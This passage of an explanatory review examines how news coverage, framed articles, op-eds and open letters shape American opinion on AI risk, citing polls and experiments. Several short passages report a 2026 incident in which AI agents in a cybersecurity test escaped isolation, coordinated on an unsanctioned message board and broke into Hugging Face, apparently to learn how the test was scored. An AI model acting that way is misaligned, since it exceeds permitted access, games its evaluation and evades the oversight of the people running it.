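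High numbers on other poll questions do not necessarily show that people consider AI important compared with other issues. Eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that human control of AI should be a high priority, but the question covered only priorities within AI policy, so they did not have to choose between AI and inflation. Agenda-setting research concerns how people rank different issues, and on that measure coverage had not made AI a leading issue by early June 2026. It may have risen since. Ortutay and Sanders noted in October that the data centres that power AI had become prominent in major midterm races, though a voter angry about a data centre might name electricity prices as the issue instead.

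### When did opinion change?

The share of Americans who told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38 percent in December 2022 to 52 percent in August 2023, and has stayed close to that level since. Almost all of the increase therefore took place within about eight months. (Comparisons with 2021, when Pew first asked the question, need some caution because that version asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs".) The timing is consistent with coverage having made people more worried, since those months included the first wave of news about ChatGPT and the best-known public warnings about extinction, but millions of people also tried ChatGPT for themselves during the same period.

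In Gallup's polls, by contrast, the share who said AI did more harm than good fell from 40 percent in 2023 to 31 percent in 2025, then rose to 39 percent in 2026. The fall is hard to explain if each year's coverage simply adds to the previous year's worry. Among adults under 30, the share was 30 percent in 2023, 27 percent in 2024, 36 percent in 2025 and 47 percent in 2026. Young adults were more negative in 2025 than in 2023, while the public as a whole was less negative, and anyone who attributes these changes to news that everyone saw would need to explain the difference.

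Long, comparable series like these are scarce. Dreksler and colleagues listed the lack of high-quality tracking studies among the main gaps in the field, and Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* makes the same point. Researchers mostly lack the monthly opinion data they would need to compare opinion with coverage.

### Do people who follow the news think differently?

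Another approach is to compare people who follow the news with people who don't. *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) did this with a random-sample panel, interviewing 1,936 American adults in March 2020 and 1,205 of them again that autumn. The first interview asked people what first came to mind when they thought about AI. Thirteen percent gave answers that fit a "Pandora's box" frame, in which AI runs out of control or does great damage, and 9 percent gave answers that fit a "social progress" frame. Another 11 percent mentioned science fiction, often the *Terminator* films.

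People who followed technology news more often were more likely to mention each of two frames, progress and Pandora's box. Of 114 news stories sampled from the period, 55 percent used the progress frame and 33 percent used the Pandora's box frame. The public mentioned Pandora's box more often than progress, so people must have been drawing on something besides the news.

The second interview allowed Brewer and colleagues to look at change. Leaving out the other variables, their model amounts to:

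support in autumn = 0.48 × support in spring + 0.10 × technology news use

Support is measured from 0 to 4, and news use in steps from less than a few times a month to nearly every day. If two people at opposite ends of the news scale began with the same level of support, the one who followed the news nearly every day would score about 0.3 points higher in the autumn. Brewer and colleagues call this effect modest. They attribute it to the mostly positive coverage at the time, reasoning that people tend to adopt the frame they hear more often.

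The model accounts for each person's earlier attitude, so it is better evidence than a single survey, but it does not show that the news caused the change. People who enjoy technology read more about it, and they may have become more positive about AI in 2020 for other reasons, such as its use in the pandemic. The survey also asked about technology news in general, so it can't show what anyone had read about AI.

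Yan, Morrow and colleagues (2025), in *The origin of public concerns over AI supercharging misinformation*, found that people who saw AI news more often were more likely to be concerned. In August 2023 they asked 1,000 American adults how concerned they were that AI could spread misinformation in the 2024 presidential election, and 83.4 percent were somewhat or very concerned. Each step up a seven-step scale of how often people saw AI news was associated with 1.28 times the odds of being concerned. Starting from the average level of concern, that is the difference between a probability of about 83 percent and one of about 87 percent. People who got AI news from television were also more likely to be concerned. People who had used tools such as ChatGPT were not clearly more or less concerned than those who hadn't.

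These results are weaker than they may appear. Yan and colleagues used a quota sample rather than a random one. They also interviewed people only once, so the link may exist because worried people sought out more AI news. They counted "don't know" as not concerned, which alone could produce part of the link, because people who avoid AI news are probably the most likely to give that answer. Television was the only one of seven news sources with a statistically significant result. If none of the seven were related to concern, there would still be about a 30 percent chance of at least one significant result at the usual threshold. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that age may explain some of the television finding, which was strongest among people aged 65 and over.

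The two studies are compatible, since someone can support AI research and still fear deepfakes at election time. The change in direction also fits the shift towards more critical coverage after 2020. However, Eom and colleagues found in late 2025 that people who more closely followed stories about the politics and ethics of new technologies still supported AI research and its funding more strongly. If critical coverage were turning its readers against AI, we would expect the opposite. A simpler explanation is that interest in technology leads people both to follow the news and to favour research.

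### What else could have made people worry?

Personal use of AI may also shape what people believe about it. The Quinnipiac University Poll of March 2026 found that Americans were using AI more while thinking worse of it, and people can discover that chatbots invent facts without reading about it in the news. Eom and colleagues found that 53 percent had seen AI give a wrong answer that sounded real. But use does not predict worry very well. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) found that half of Americans were worried about AI in August 2026, as were 48 percent of those who used it every day.

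Worry about jobs is probably more important. Gallup found that 79 percent expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over ten years, up from 73 percent in 2025. In Quinnipiac University polls, the share expecting fewer jobs rose from 56 percent in April 2025 to 70 percent in March 2026. YouGov (2026) found no significant change between September 2025 and February 2026, so the increase may have come in bursts. Some of this fear comes from what people see at work. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that he could picture self-driving trucks running on his motorway day and night. But he had not lost his job to one, and his idea of the future must come partly from what he has read or watched.

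Data centres affect people through their electricity bills. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a poll in which 29 percent named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern, 24 percent named blackouts, and 21 percent named job losses. Only 12 percent would support a data centre that added $50 to monthly energy prices. Someone with those worries may tell Pew that they are more concerned than excited about AI without having an opinion on whether it will escape human control.

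### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot".

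Researchers who use the autumn polls to study the effect of coverage have to account for this event. Quinnipiac cited recent warnings about rogue AI agents when it introduced its September results. By early October, Ortutay and Sanders were reporting that AI company leaders had called for a slowdown and that President Trump had opposed one. A person who told a pollster in late September that AI threatened humanity might have been reacting to the break-in, to the way a newspaper described it, or to the executives' call for a slowdown.

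The break-in did not worsen every measure of opinion. In Quinnipiac's polls, 55 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives in March and 53 percent did in September, which is no real change. The break-in also can't explain the increase in negative views that Gallup found, because Gallup finished interviewing in May. However, YouGov titled its September poll *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), and Rutgers found that the share of Americans who were angry about AI rose from 19 percent in late 2024 to 30 percent in August 2026. The break-in may have raised specific fears about AI agents without changing what people expected from AI in their own lives. Quinnipiac's polls can't confirm this, because Quinnipiac reported no earlier figure to compare with its 73 percent on human survival.

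### Separating an event from its coverage

Hardly anyone outside the two companies witnessed the break-in, so without coverage it would have had almost no effect on public opinion. For an event like this, it makes more sense to ask whether more coverage or a different frame would have changed people's reactions. People would notice job losses and electricity bills, by contrast, even if no journalist wrote about them.

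To answer that question, researchers would need to interview the same people before and after an event and record what they actually read and watched. Yan and colleagues suggest using digital records of media use, since people remember their own habits badly. Researchers could then compare groups that lived through the same events but saw different amounts of coverage. Suppose the share who think AI may escape human control rises from 50 to 60 percent among people whose usual news sources led with the break-in, and from 49 to 55 percent among people whose sources barely mentioned it. The effect of the extra coverage would be:

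(60 − 50) − (55 − 49) = 4 percentage points

Subtracting the second group's change from the first's removes whatever affected both groups equally, such as a new product or a rise in unemployment. This works only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the story. It would also miss part of the effect if people in the second group heard about the story from friends or from outlets that copied it.

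The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked Americans many of the same questions in February and March 2026 and again between mid-June and 19 July, and it broke down the answers by how much people used AI. Another round would show what had changed since the summer, and whether it had changed among people who never use AI.

Coverage that arrives without a new event would better test whether coverage itself changes beliefs. When California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the break-in, the story returned to the news although the agents had done nothing further. The Axios report on "surrendering human free will", nine days later, was mostly about what executives believed and had said. A pollster who asked the same question every day that month could compare the answers before and after each date. But with 1,000 respondents before and 1,000 after, a difference of less than about 4 points could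 easily be chance, and distinguishing a 1-point difference from chance would take roughly 19,000 on each side. One article is unlikely to shift national opinion by even 1 point, so researchers who want to measure an article's effect usually give it to some people and not to others.

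## How far does reading a framed article move opinion?

A single message about AI can shift people's average answers by up to 15 percent of the answer scale when researchers question them within minutes. Most shifts are smaller, and some are too small to detect. The largest shifts occur on questions that closely match what people just read. Support for regulating AI moved much less, by about 3 or 4 percent of the scale in two experiments that measured it.

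These figures come from randomised experiments with messages that range from one sentence to a mock news article of more than 400 words.

### One sentence

In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) tested the shortest messages. They included these messages in the March 2020 survey in which Brewer and colleagues also asked 1,936 American adults what came to mind about AI.

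Everyone first read a definition of AI, and a control group then went straight to the questions. A second group read that, according to some people, AI can "make people safer, improve lives, and solve many of the world's problems". A third group read that AI brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity", and a fourth read both sentences. Participants said whether they supported developing AI, spending public money on AI research, and banning AI altogether. The researchers combined the answers into a score from 0 to 4, where 4 was the most favourable to AI.

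The average score was 2.59 after the hopeful sentence, 2.50 with no sentence and 2.41 after the frightening one. The 0.18 gap between the hopeful and frightening groups was statistically significant, but neither differed clearly from the control group. People who read both sentences averaged 2.55.

A sentence may still have some effect. With about 480 people per group, a group's average score had to differ from the control group's by roughly 0.16 to be significant under the researchers' test, and each sentence moved the average by only 0.09. A larger experiment might well confirm effects of that size.

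Bingaman and colleagues also varied the pictures beside the text. Some people saw none, while others saw Alexa and Siri, friendly household robots, or the menacing machines of the *Terminator* and *Avengers* films. The pictures made no clear difference alone, but they did in combination with the sentences. Support was highest (2.70) when the hopeful sentence appeared with Alexa and Siri, and lowest (2.22) when the frightening one appeared with the film machines. That gap is more than twice as large as the one between the sentences alone. However, these were the highest and lowest of 16 small groups, which would have differed somewhat by chance anyway.

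### Headlines about extinction

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) used headlines to test a common complaint about coverage of existential risk, that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms such as bias and misinformation. They call this the distraction hypothesis. In 2023, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender argued in *Scientific American* that people should focus on the real harm AI was causing rather than on "end-of-humanity hype", and *Nature* published an editorial with a similar argument. Critics who hold this view add that the distraction suits technology companies, which would presumably rather discuss hypothetical future machines than products that regulators could inspect today.

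Researchers ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total. Study 1 had 3,000 Americans, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans. In each study, one group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about existential risk. Other groups read five about immediate harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* to keep the prose similar across subjects.

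In all three studies, participants rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant their impact would be. The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points in Study 1 and 0.25 points in Study 3, on a scale from 1 to 5. Study 3 also used a scale from 1 to 10, where the increase was 0.31 points but the evidence for it was weaker.

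If the distraction hypothesis were right, the same headlines should have lowered people's ratings of immediate harms. The table compares those ratings with the control group's. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, so even if none of the effects were real, three or four would probably have looked significant by chance. The adjusted p-values account for this, and values below 0.05 are usually considered significant.

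| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven changes are increases, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. Only the Study 1 result is clearly significant. It suggests that headlines about extinction also made people think AI was more capable of causing immediate harm, perhaps because alarming news about AI makes all of AI's dangers seem more plausible.

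The exception is the impact rating in Study 2, which fell by 0.42 points and narrowly missed significance after adjustment. Contrast could explain the drop, since a biased hiring program may seem minor to someone who has just read five headlines about the end of humanity. But the headlines, if anything, made people think immediate harms more likely, so even Study 2 does not show a general loss of concern.

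Study 3 repeated the test with more people and asked each to rate every statement instead of one chosen at random. The impact rating did not fall, and the margin of error rules out a drop of more than about 0.2 points. That makes Study 3 the stronger evidence, but the two results differ by more than chance would usually produce, so the change in design or the British participants in Study 2 may have affected the results.

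The impact ratings are also hard to interpret. Participants thought existential harms much less likely than immediate ones, but rated their impact, if they happened, about the same. They probably gave a high rating to anything that sounded bad, rather than believing that human extinction is no worse than misinformation.

These results count against the idea that reading about extinction makes people care less about immediate harms. They don't address the related complaint that attention to extinction takes space and time away from those harms. A front page has room for only a few stories and a legislature has time for only a few hearings. An editor who runs a story on extinction may drop one about a faulty welfare algorithm, and readers would be less concerned about the algorithm because they never heard of it. Rating scales can't capture this trade-off, since people can give every danger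 a high score. Hoes and Gilardi also asked people to rank the dangers, which forces a choice, but their article concentrates on the ratings.

### A paragraph about electricity

In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) tested a negative and a positive version of a single paragraph on 2,142 Americans, with a control group that read nothing. The negative version warned that adding AI to every Google search would use as much electricity in a year as Ireland does. The positive version said that AI could cut energy use in American buildings by about 8 percent by 2050, and by much more if combined with efficiency policies and low-carbon power.

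On a scale from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive), the control group rated AI's effect on the environment at 8.5 on average. The positive paragraph raised the average by 20.5 points and the negative one lowered it by 29.4. These are large shifts, but many participants had probably never seen figures for AI's electricity use, so the paragraph may have changed their evaluations as well as their weights in the weighted sum.

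The effects were smaller on questions further from the text. The negative paragraph lowered expectations of AI's effect on humanity by 10.5 points. It raised support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by 5.4 points, which was significant only on a one-sided test, used because the researchers had predicted the direction. A two-sided test would have given a p-value of about 0.054. The positive paragraph lowered support for regulation by 4.2 points, which was not significant even on the one-sided test. It raised support for subsidising AI-controlled heating and cooling by 15.4 points, probably because the paragraph was about saving energy in buildings.

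Brodeur and colleagues also varied the credited source. Half of each group read a version that credited a scientist or scientific study, and the other half read one that credited a news article. The only outcome that differed between the two halves was the preference for AI-enabled fridges.

The two versions differed by only a few words and gave the same figures, so readers could easily have missed whether the information came from scientists or journalists. The result is therefore weak evidence that readers don't care which of the two they hear from. None of these experiments compared the same paragraph under the name of a leading newspaper and under that of a tabloid, so they don't show whether an outlet's standing makes its message more persuasive.

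### A full article

Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025) used the longest texts. In May 2024 they surveyed 3,165 Americans from an online panel, matched to the census on age, gender, education, region and race. Everyone read a short definition of AI. The control group read nothing else, one group also read a 426-word mock news article on AI's benefits, and another read a 405-word one on its risks. The two articles covered the same topics. On education, for example, the benefits article described teaching tailored to each student, and the risks article said students might never learn to write and would spend more time with devices than with teachers. The experiment is therefore mainly evidence about immediate harms.

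Participants first rated AI's future effect on jobs, health care, public safety, education and quality of life, from 1 (definitely negative) to 7 (definitely positive). Compared with the control group, the benefit article raised the average rating by 0.40 points and the risk article lowered it by 0.80.

The effects on regulation were smaller. The risk article raised the importance people gave to federal regulation by 0.21 points on a seven-point scale, but the benefit article did not detectably lower it. This makes sense, because someone who expects AI to improve medicine may still want the government to supervise it. Brodeur and colleagues similarly found that neither of these positive messages clearly reduced support for regulation.

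The risk article also affected broader beliefs. It lowered confidence (by 0.22 points) that science can overcome problems, and raised agreement (by 0.31 points) that scientists should understand all the problems that might arise before releasing more AI applications. The benefit article changed neither belief.

One reason for caution about the study is that its text reports exactly the same effects (+0.24 for the benefit article and −0.67 for the risk article), with the same p-values, for both support for developing AI and the belief that its benefits outweigh its risks. This could be a coincidence, but a copying error seems more likely, so the direction of these effects is more trustworthy than their size.

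The researchers also removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on the article page. This didn't affect the control group, which had no article to read. That left 1,330 people in the control group, 829 in the benefit group and 877 in the risk group. If patient readers think differently about AI from impatient ones, some of the difference between the article groups and the control group reflects who stayed in the study. Comparing the two article groups with each other is more reliable, because the 30-second minimum applied to both. On the first outcome, they differed by 1.20 points.

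In *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication*, Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger (2026) found that the effect of a frame can depend on how the article describes the AI. They gave 862 people in Germany a news-style article about a chatbot that had answered patients' questions better than doctors did. When the article described the chatbot in neutral terms, stressing progress produced 0.43 points more trust in the AI, on a seven-point scale, than stressing risk. When a few words instead described the chatbot as warm and empathetic, or as precise and objective, this gap shrank to almost nothing.

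In a second experiment, 868 people read a framed article about AI and labour shortages and then talked to a chatbot about brain-computer interfaces. The frame had no detectable direct effect on how much they trusted the chatbot. Risk framing made people slightly more fearful, however, which lowered their trust a little. A few minutes of using AI may therefore affect trust more than an article read beforehand, but the article and the conversation were about different subjects, which could also explain the result.

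### Putting the effects on a common scale

The researchers used different answer scales, so their raw numbers are not comparable. A simple adjustment is to divide each shift by the distance between the lowest and highest possible answers:

share of range = shift ÷ (highest possible answer − lowest possible answer)

For example, a scale from 1 to 7 has a range of 6, so a shift of 0.80 is 13.3 percent of it.

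| Experiment | Comparison | Outcome | Shift | Share of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bingaman and colleagues | Hopeful or frightening sentence | Support for AI | 0.18 on 0–4 | 4.5% |
| Hoes and Gilardi, Study 3 | Existential headlines or none | AI's capability to cause existential harm | 0.25 on 1–5 | 6.3% |
| Brodeur and colleagues | Negative paragraph or none | AI's effect on the environment | 29.4 on −100 to 100 | 14.7% |
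| Brodeur and colleagues | Negative paragraph or none | Support for environmental regulation | 5.4 on −100 to 100 | 2.7% |
| Silva Luna and colleagues | Progress or risk article | Trust in AI | 0.43 on 1–7 | 7.2% |
| Palm and colleagues | Risk article or definition only | AI's effect on jobs, health care and so on | 0.80 on 1–7 | 13.3% |
| Palm and colleagues | Risk article or definition only | Importance of federal regulation | 0.21 on 1–7 | 3.5% |

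How closely the question matches the text seems to matter more than the text's length. The two largest shifts were both on questions about effects the text had just described, and one paragraph about electricity moved its main outcome slightly more than a 405-word article moved its own. People who accept that AI uses a lot of electricity, or that it may damage schools, may still not support a new rule, for instance because they doubt that the government would write a good one. Many also supported regulation before reading anything, which left less room for an increase.

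Unlike the share of range, a standardised effect size takes into account how much individual answers vary, because it divides the shift by their standard deviation. Bingaman and colleagues report a standardised effect size of 0.17 between their two sentences, which they regard as small. If answers had varied half as much and the shift had been the same, the effect size would have been twice as large, but the share of range would still have been 4.5 percent.

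The share of range also depends on the scale the researchers choose. In Study 3, Hoes and Gilardi measured AI's perceived capability to cause existential harm on two scales. The effect was 6.3 percent of the range on the 1-to-5 scale but 3.4 percent on the 1-to-10 scale. Small differences between rows of the table therefore mean little.

These percentages also don't show how many people changed their minds. An average shift of 13.3 percent could mean that everyone moved a little less than one point, or that about one person in seven moved from one end of the scale to the other and nobody else moved.

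### Tests by organisations with a message to promote

Advocacy groups have also tested messages about AI, mainly to find out what they should say. The FrameWorks Institute is an American non-profit that advises charities and campaigners on communication. Its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes surveys of 7,867 American adults between July 2022 and March 2023. The researchers compared 32 short messages, most of them about bias and justice, with no message.

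Most of the changes the institute cites to support its advice were between 2 and 7 percent of the control group's score. For example, one message described AI as "echoing" society's biases. It raised agreement that biased generative AI causes harm by 1.75 percent, which was not statistically significant. A version that tied the echo to the interests of powerful people raised agreement by 6.5 percent. When researchers test 32 messages on several outcomes and recommend those that did best, some will have done well by chance, and their effects would probably be smaller in a repeat test.

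The FrameWorks Institute also recommends defining AI as a computer process that finds patterns in large amounts of data and isn't conscious like a human. In interviews and focus groups, some participants who had said that AI might take over seemed reassured by this definition. This evidence is weak because the focus groups had only 36 members and neither they nor the interviews had a control group.

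The reassurance is also flawed, because a system doesn't have to be conscious to act against its operators' wishes. Nobody needed to assume that OpenAI's agents were conscious to explain their break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. The institute treats existential fear as a misconception that the definition corrects, but a person can accept the whole definition and still have good reason to worry about losing control.

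The Seismic Foundation, which wants public pressure for AI regulation, asked 1,063 Americans to compare 18 messages, three on each of six themes (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025, *From Catastrophic to Concrete*). Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages. This method, called maximum difference scaling, forces people to choose between messages instead of rating them all highly.

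Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst. Existential risk came last or second to last in most demographic groups, though it was fourth of the six themes among people aged 18 to 24. Each theme had only three messages, so the wording of one could change the result considerably. A single line about a chatbot therapist that made someone doubt what was real sharply lowered the average for mental health.

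The test shows which of the 18 messages people prefer, but without a control group it can't show whether any of them changes opinion. One message would have come first even if none had any effect. The result is therefore compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's finding that existential headlines change beliefs. A reader may become more convinced that AI could cause a catastrophe but still feel more inclined to sign a petition about jobs.

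Trippenbach and colleagues are open about their interest in the answer. They consider existential risk real and want campaigns on jobs and children to lead to laws that would also reduce it. Their concern about existential risk makes the poor result for existential messages somewhat more believable, but the result also supports the strategy they recommend. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death and struggle with dangers they can't relate to their own lives, though they acknowledge inferring this from research on other subjects.

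### What happens after people stop reading?

Participants in these experiments could not choose what to read, and most of the messages were one-sided. Inattention is also a problem in online panels. Silva Luna and colleagues had planned to exclude anyone who gave the same answer to every question in more than one set, but relaxed the rule after finding that it would remove about three-quarters of their participants. Careless answers add noise and can make a real effect look smaller.

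The researchers also measured opinion straight after the reading, and none report whether the effects lasted even a few days. The best clues come from experiments on other political subjects in which researchers question the same people again later.

One team of political scientists ran three such experiments with material attributed to Fox News or MSNBC. Two, in July 2021, were about breaking up large technology companies. Participants read two short articles or watched a video clip, while a comparison group got a piece about food. Everyone then chose which of nine companies the government should break up, and chose again about a week later. The table shows how much the average number of companies chosen differed from the comparison group's.

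| Message | Straight after | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Fox articles, against break-ups | −0.21 | About 0 |
| MSNBC articles, for break-ups | +0.17 | +0.24 |
| Fox video, against break-ups | −0.31 | −0.11 |
| MSNBC video, for break-ups | +0.49 | +0.23 |

On average, about half of the effect remained after a week, though one effect disappeared and another appeared to grow. Only 38 percent of participants in the article experiment and 54 percent in the video experiment returned for the second survey. In the team's earlier experiment, on legalising marijuana, the effect of a Fox article was at least as large after two weeks as on the first day. By contrast, Hill and colleagues (2013) found that the effects of campaign advertising faded fairly quickly.

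A rough calculation shows what this could mean for public opinion about AI. Suppose that 5 percent of American adults read an article like the one Palm and colleagues used, that it raises the importance they give to federal regulation by 0.21 points, and that half of this remains after a week. The national average would then have risen by:

0.05 × 0.21 × 0.5 ≈ 0.005 points on a seven-point scale

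No ordinary poll could detect such a change. Articles like this could noticeably move national opinion only through repetition.

Little is known about how much repetition adds. In the marijuana experiment, some people read a partisan article in each of two successive weeks, and the second article had no clear additional effect. But the estimate was so imprecise that the effect of two Fox articles could have been anywhere from about five times the effect of one, in the opposite direction, to nearly six times in the same direction. Levendusky (2013) found that a second exposure to partisan news had a further effect, though smaller than the first, while Lecheler and de Vreese (2013) found that repetition added nothing.

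According to the paper on the marijuana experiment, testing the effect of a second Fox article would take about 12,000 participants with a stripped-down design and more than 36,000 with the full design, even if the second article had as much effect as the first. If it had less effect, as seems likely, the test would need more people still. It would also measure only the difference between one article and two, whereas a regular newspaper reader may see dozens of stories about AI in a year.

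## Do op-eds and open letters change minds?

An op-ed, an opinion article by an outside writer, can noticeably change its readers' views on policy, and about half of the change remains a month later. This was measured in experiments using op-eds on trains, taxes and other subjects unrelated to AI. Nobody appears to have run a similar experiment on the open letters and essays about AI risk that drew wide attention in 2023. Officials quoted some of them, but this is better evidence of influence on how politicians described AI risk than on what governments did about it.

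### A month after reading an op-ed

In *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018) ran nearly the same experiment on two groups of Americans. The first was 3,571 people from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The second was 2,181 journalists, congressional staff, law professors, financiers and other professionals they considered elites, out of 32,498 they had emailed.

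The researchers randomly assigned each person to read either one real op-ed, laid out as the newspaper had published it, or no op-ed. All the op-eds argued for libertarian positions. The table shows how far, on a seven-point scale, each op-ed moved answers to the main question on its subject. Positive numbers are shifts towards the writer's view.

| Subject of the op-ed | General sample | Elites |
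|---|---|---|
| Spending on railways and other infrastructure | +0.44 | +0.44 |
| Climate change | +0.43 | Not tested |
| A flat income tax | +0.85 | +0.41 |
| Health care for veterans | +0.77 | +0.05 |
| Wall Street | +0.92 | +0.79 |

Every shift was statistically significant except the elites' shift on veterans. In the general sample, the shifts were between 7 and 15 percent of the answer scale, about as large as the biggest effects in the experiments with AI messages. Elites moved less. Across all the questions on each subject, their average effect was 0.28 standard deviations, compared with 0.52 in the general sample, according to *Errata on Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018)*. People who work in politics have probably heard most of the arguments before, so an op-ed gives them less new information.

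Ten days later, the researchers asked the same questions again without showing anyone the op-eds. About half of the original effect remained. They questioned the general sample again after 30 days and found almost no further decline. Coppock and colleagues suggest that an op-ed briefly brings certain considerations to mind (a temporary change in the weights in the weighted sum) and also teaches readers new information that they retain.

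Democrats and Republicans both moved towards the libertarian writers' views, though Democrats moved less (0.58 points, compared with 0.88 for Republicans, in the general sample). That is encouraging for anyone hoping to persuade political opponents about AI, but the researchers say their estimates may be an upper bound, because people outside an experiment choose what to read. Fewer than 7 percent of the elites who received an email took part, and they may have been unusually willing to read and consider an argument. Two of the three researchers also worked at the Cato Institute, the libertarian think tank whose scholars wrote four of the op-eds. Cato paid the general sample's participants but let the researchers publish whatever they found.

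Even a successful op-ed hardly changes national opinion. Coppock and colleagues estimate that about 0.2 percent of American adults read one, so if a tenth of them change their minds, the national shift is only 0.02 percentage points. The same article could matter much more inside a legislature. In the study, op-eds raised the share of elites who agreed with the writer by 12 percentage points on average. If 100 congressional aides who work on AI all read the same essay and responded like those elites, about 12 more of them would agree with it that day. The increase might shrink to six after ten days, but that could still be enough to affect a bill. However, the experiment did not measure whether anyone acted on a changed opinion, and aides who work on AI also hear from lobbyists and colleagues who disagree.

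Ordinary news reports may persuade people less than op-eds do. *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets* (Anand, King and colleagues, 2025) describes four experiments, run with the large German news site Focus Online, that compared how true and false stories about crime, the economy, the environment and gender equity affected readers. The choice of story strongly affected what people knew, but had almost no short-term effect on their political attitudes or policy preferences. Op-ed writers tell readers what to conclude from the facts, which reporters usually avoid doing. A news story about the break-in at Hugging Face might therefore teach readers that AI agents attacked another company without increasing their support for licensing AI developers.

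### When several outlets run a story at once

News coverage can also start a public conversation, whether or not it persuades anyone. King, Schneer and White measured this effect in *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas* (2017). They persuaded 33 mostly small American news outlets to let them choose when certain stories ran. In each experiment, two to five outlets prepared articles on one subject. The researchers picked two consecutive weeks that they expected to have similar news, then randomly chose which one the articles would run in. They did this 35 times between October 2014 and March 2016, across 11 policy areas including immigration, jobs and climate.

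On the first day, the articles increased the number of Twitter posts about the wider policy area by 19.4 percent. Over the week they produced 13,166 extra posts, which was 62.7 percent of an average day's total and a 10.4 percent increase for the week. The effect had disappeared by the sixth day. The balance of opinion in the posts also moved 2.3 percentage points in the articles' direction, perhaps because different people posted rather than because anyone changed their mind.

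Unlike McCombs and Shaw in Chapel Hill, the researchers set the timing of the coverage themselves, so the extra discussion must have come from the articles. AI was not among the 11 subjects, but a cluster of stories on AI risk seems likely to start people talking for a few days too. The effect would probably have been larger in early 2023, when AI risk was new to most people, than in late 2026, when a few more articles would add little to what they already see. The researchers also mostly chose quiet weeks, which may have made the effect larger.

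Leading newspapers may have a much bigger effect than these small outlets. When *The New York Times* ran a story on fracking and drinking water at a quiet moment, discussion of water quality rose by more than 300 percent for a day. But this was a single example that the researchers looked up afterwards, and they did not control when the story ran.

### From the pause letter to Bletchley

Between March and November 2023, several prominent warnings about AI appeared, and governments began to discuss its most extreme risks. This timing alone does not show that the warnings influenced officials, but when an official cites a warning, there is at least a documented connection.

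The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on dangers from powerful technologies, dated its open letter 22 March, but the letter made the news about a week later. Its signatories asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, according to *The Pause Letter* (Aguirre, 2024). On 29 March, *TIME* published an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thought six months was far too short. He wanted an indefinite worldwide halt and expected that without one, "literally everyone on Earth will die".

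The next day, a reporter asked about both texts at a White House briefing. The transcript, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), records laughter when the reporter read out Yudkowsky's line. "It sounds crazy," the reporter added. "But is it?" Jean-Pierre replied that officials had seen the letter and understood the concerns. She pointed to a blueprint for an AI bill of rights from the previous October and said she had nothing to announce. The two texts had reached the White House quickly, but nothing in her answers suggests that they had changed its policy.

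The letter had a clearer effect in Brussels. By 18 April, twelve members of the European Parliament had issued *A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament* (2023). They included the two politicians leading the Parliament's work on the AI Act, the European Union's main AI law. They disagreed with the pause letter's "more alarmist statements" but accepted its core message, that AI needed "significant political attention". They said they were determined to add rules for foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT, and asked Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, and President Biden to convene a global summit. None of the other responses in 2023 shows as direct a connection between a letter and a proposed law.

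The open letter did not lead to the pause it called for. Max Tegmark, who organised it, said six months later that he had not expected companies to stop (The Guardian, 2023). In April he had said that a key goal was to "mainstream the conversation" about regulation (China Daily, 2023). The letter succeeded by that measure, but he stated that goal after the letter had already made headlines.

On 13 April, the *Financial Times* published an essay by Ian Hogarth, a British investor in AI companies, who wanted to slow what he called the race to "God-like AI". On 18 June, the British government made him chair of its Foundation Model Taskforce, which had £100 million to spend on work that included AI safety research. The government's announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, cited his business career and the annual *State of AI* report that he had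 co-written since 2018, but did not mention the essay. The essay may well have brought him to ministers' attention, but the announcement does not show that it helped him get the job.

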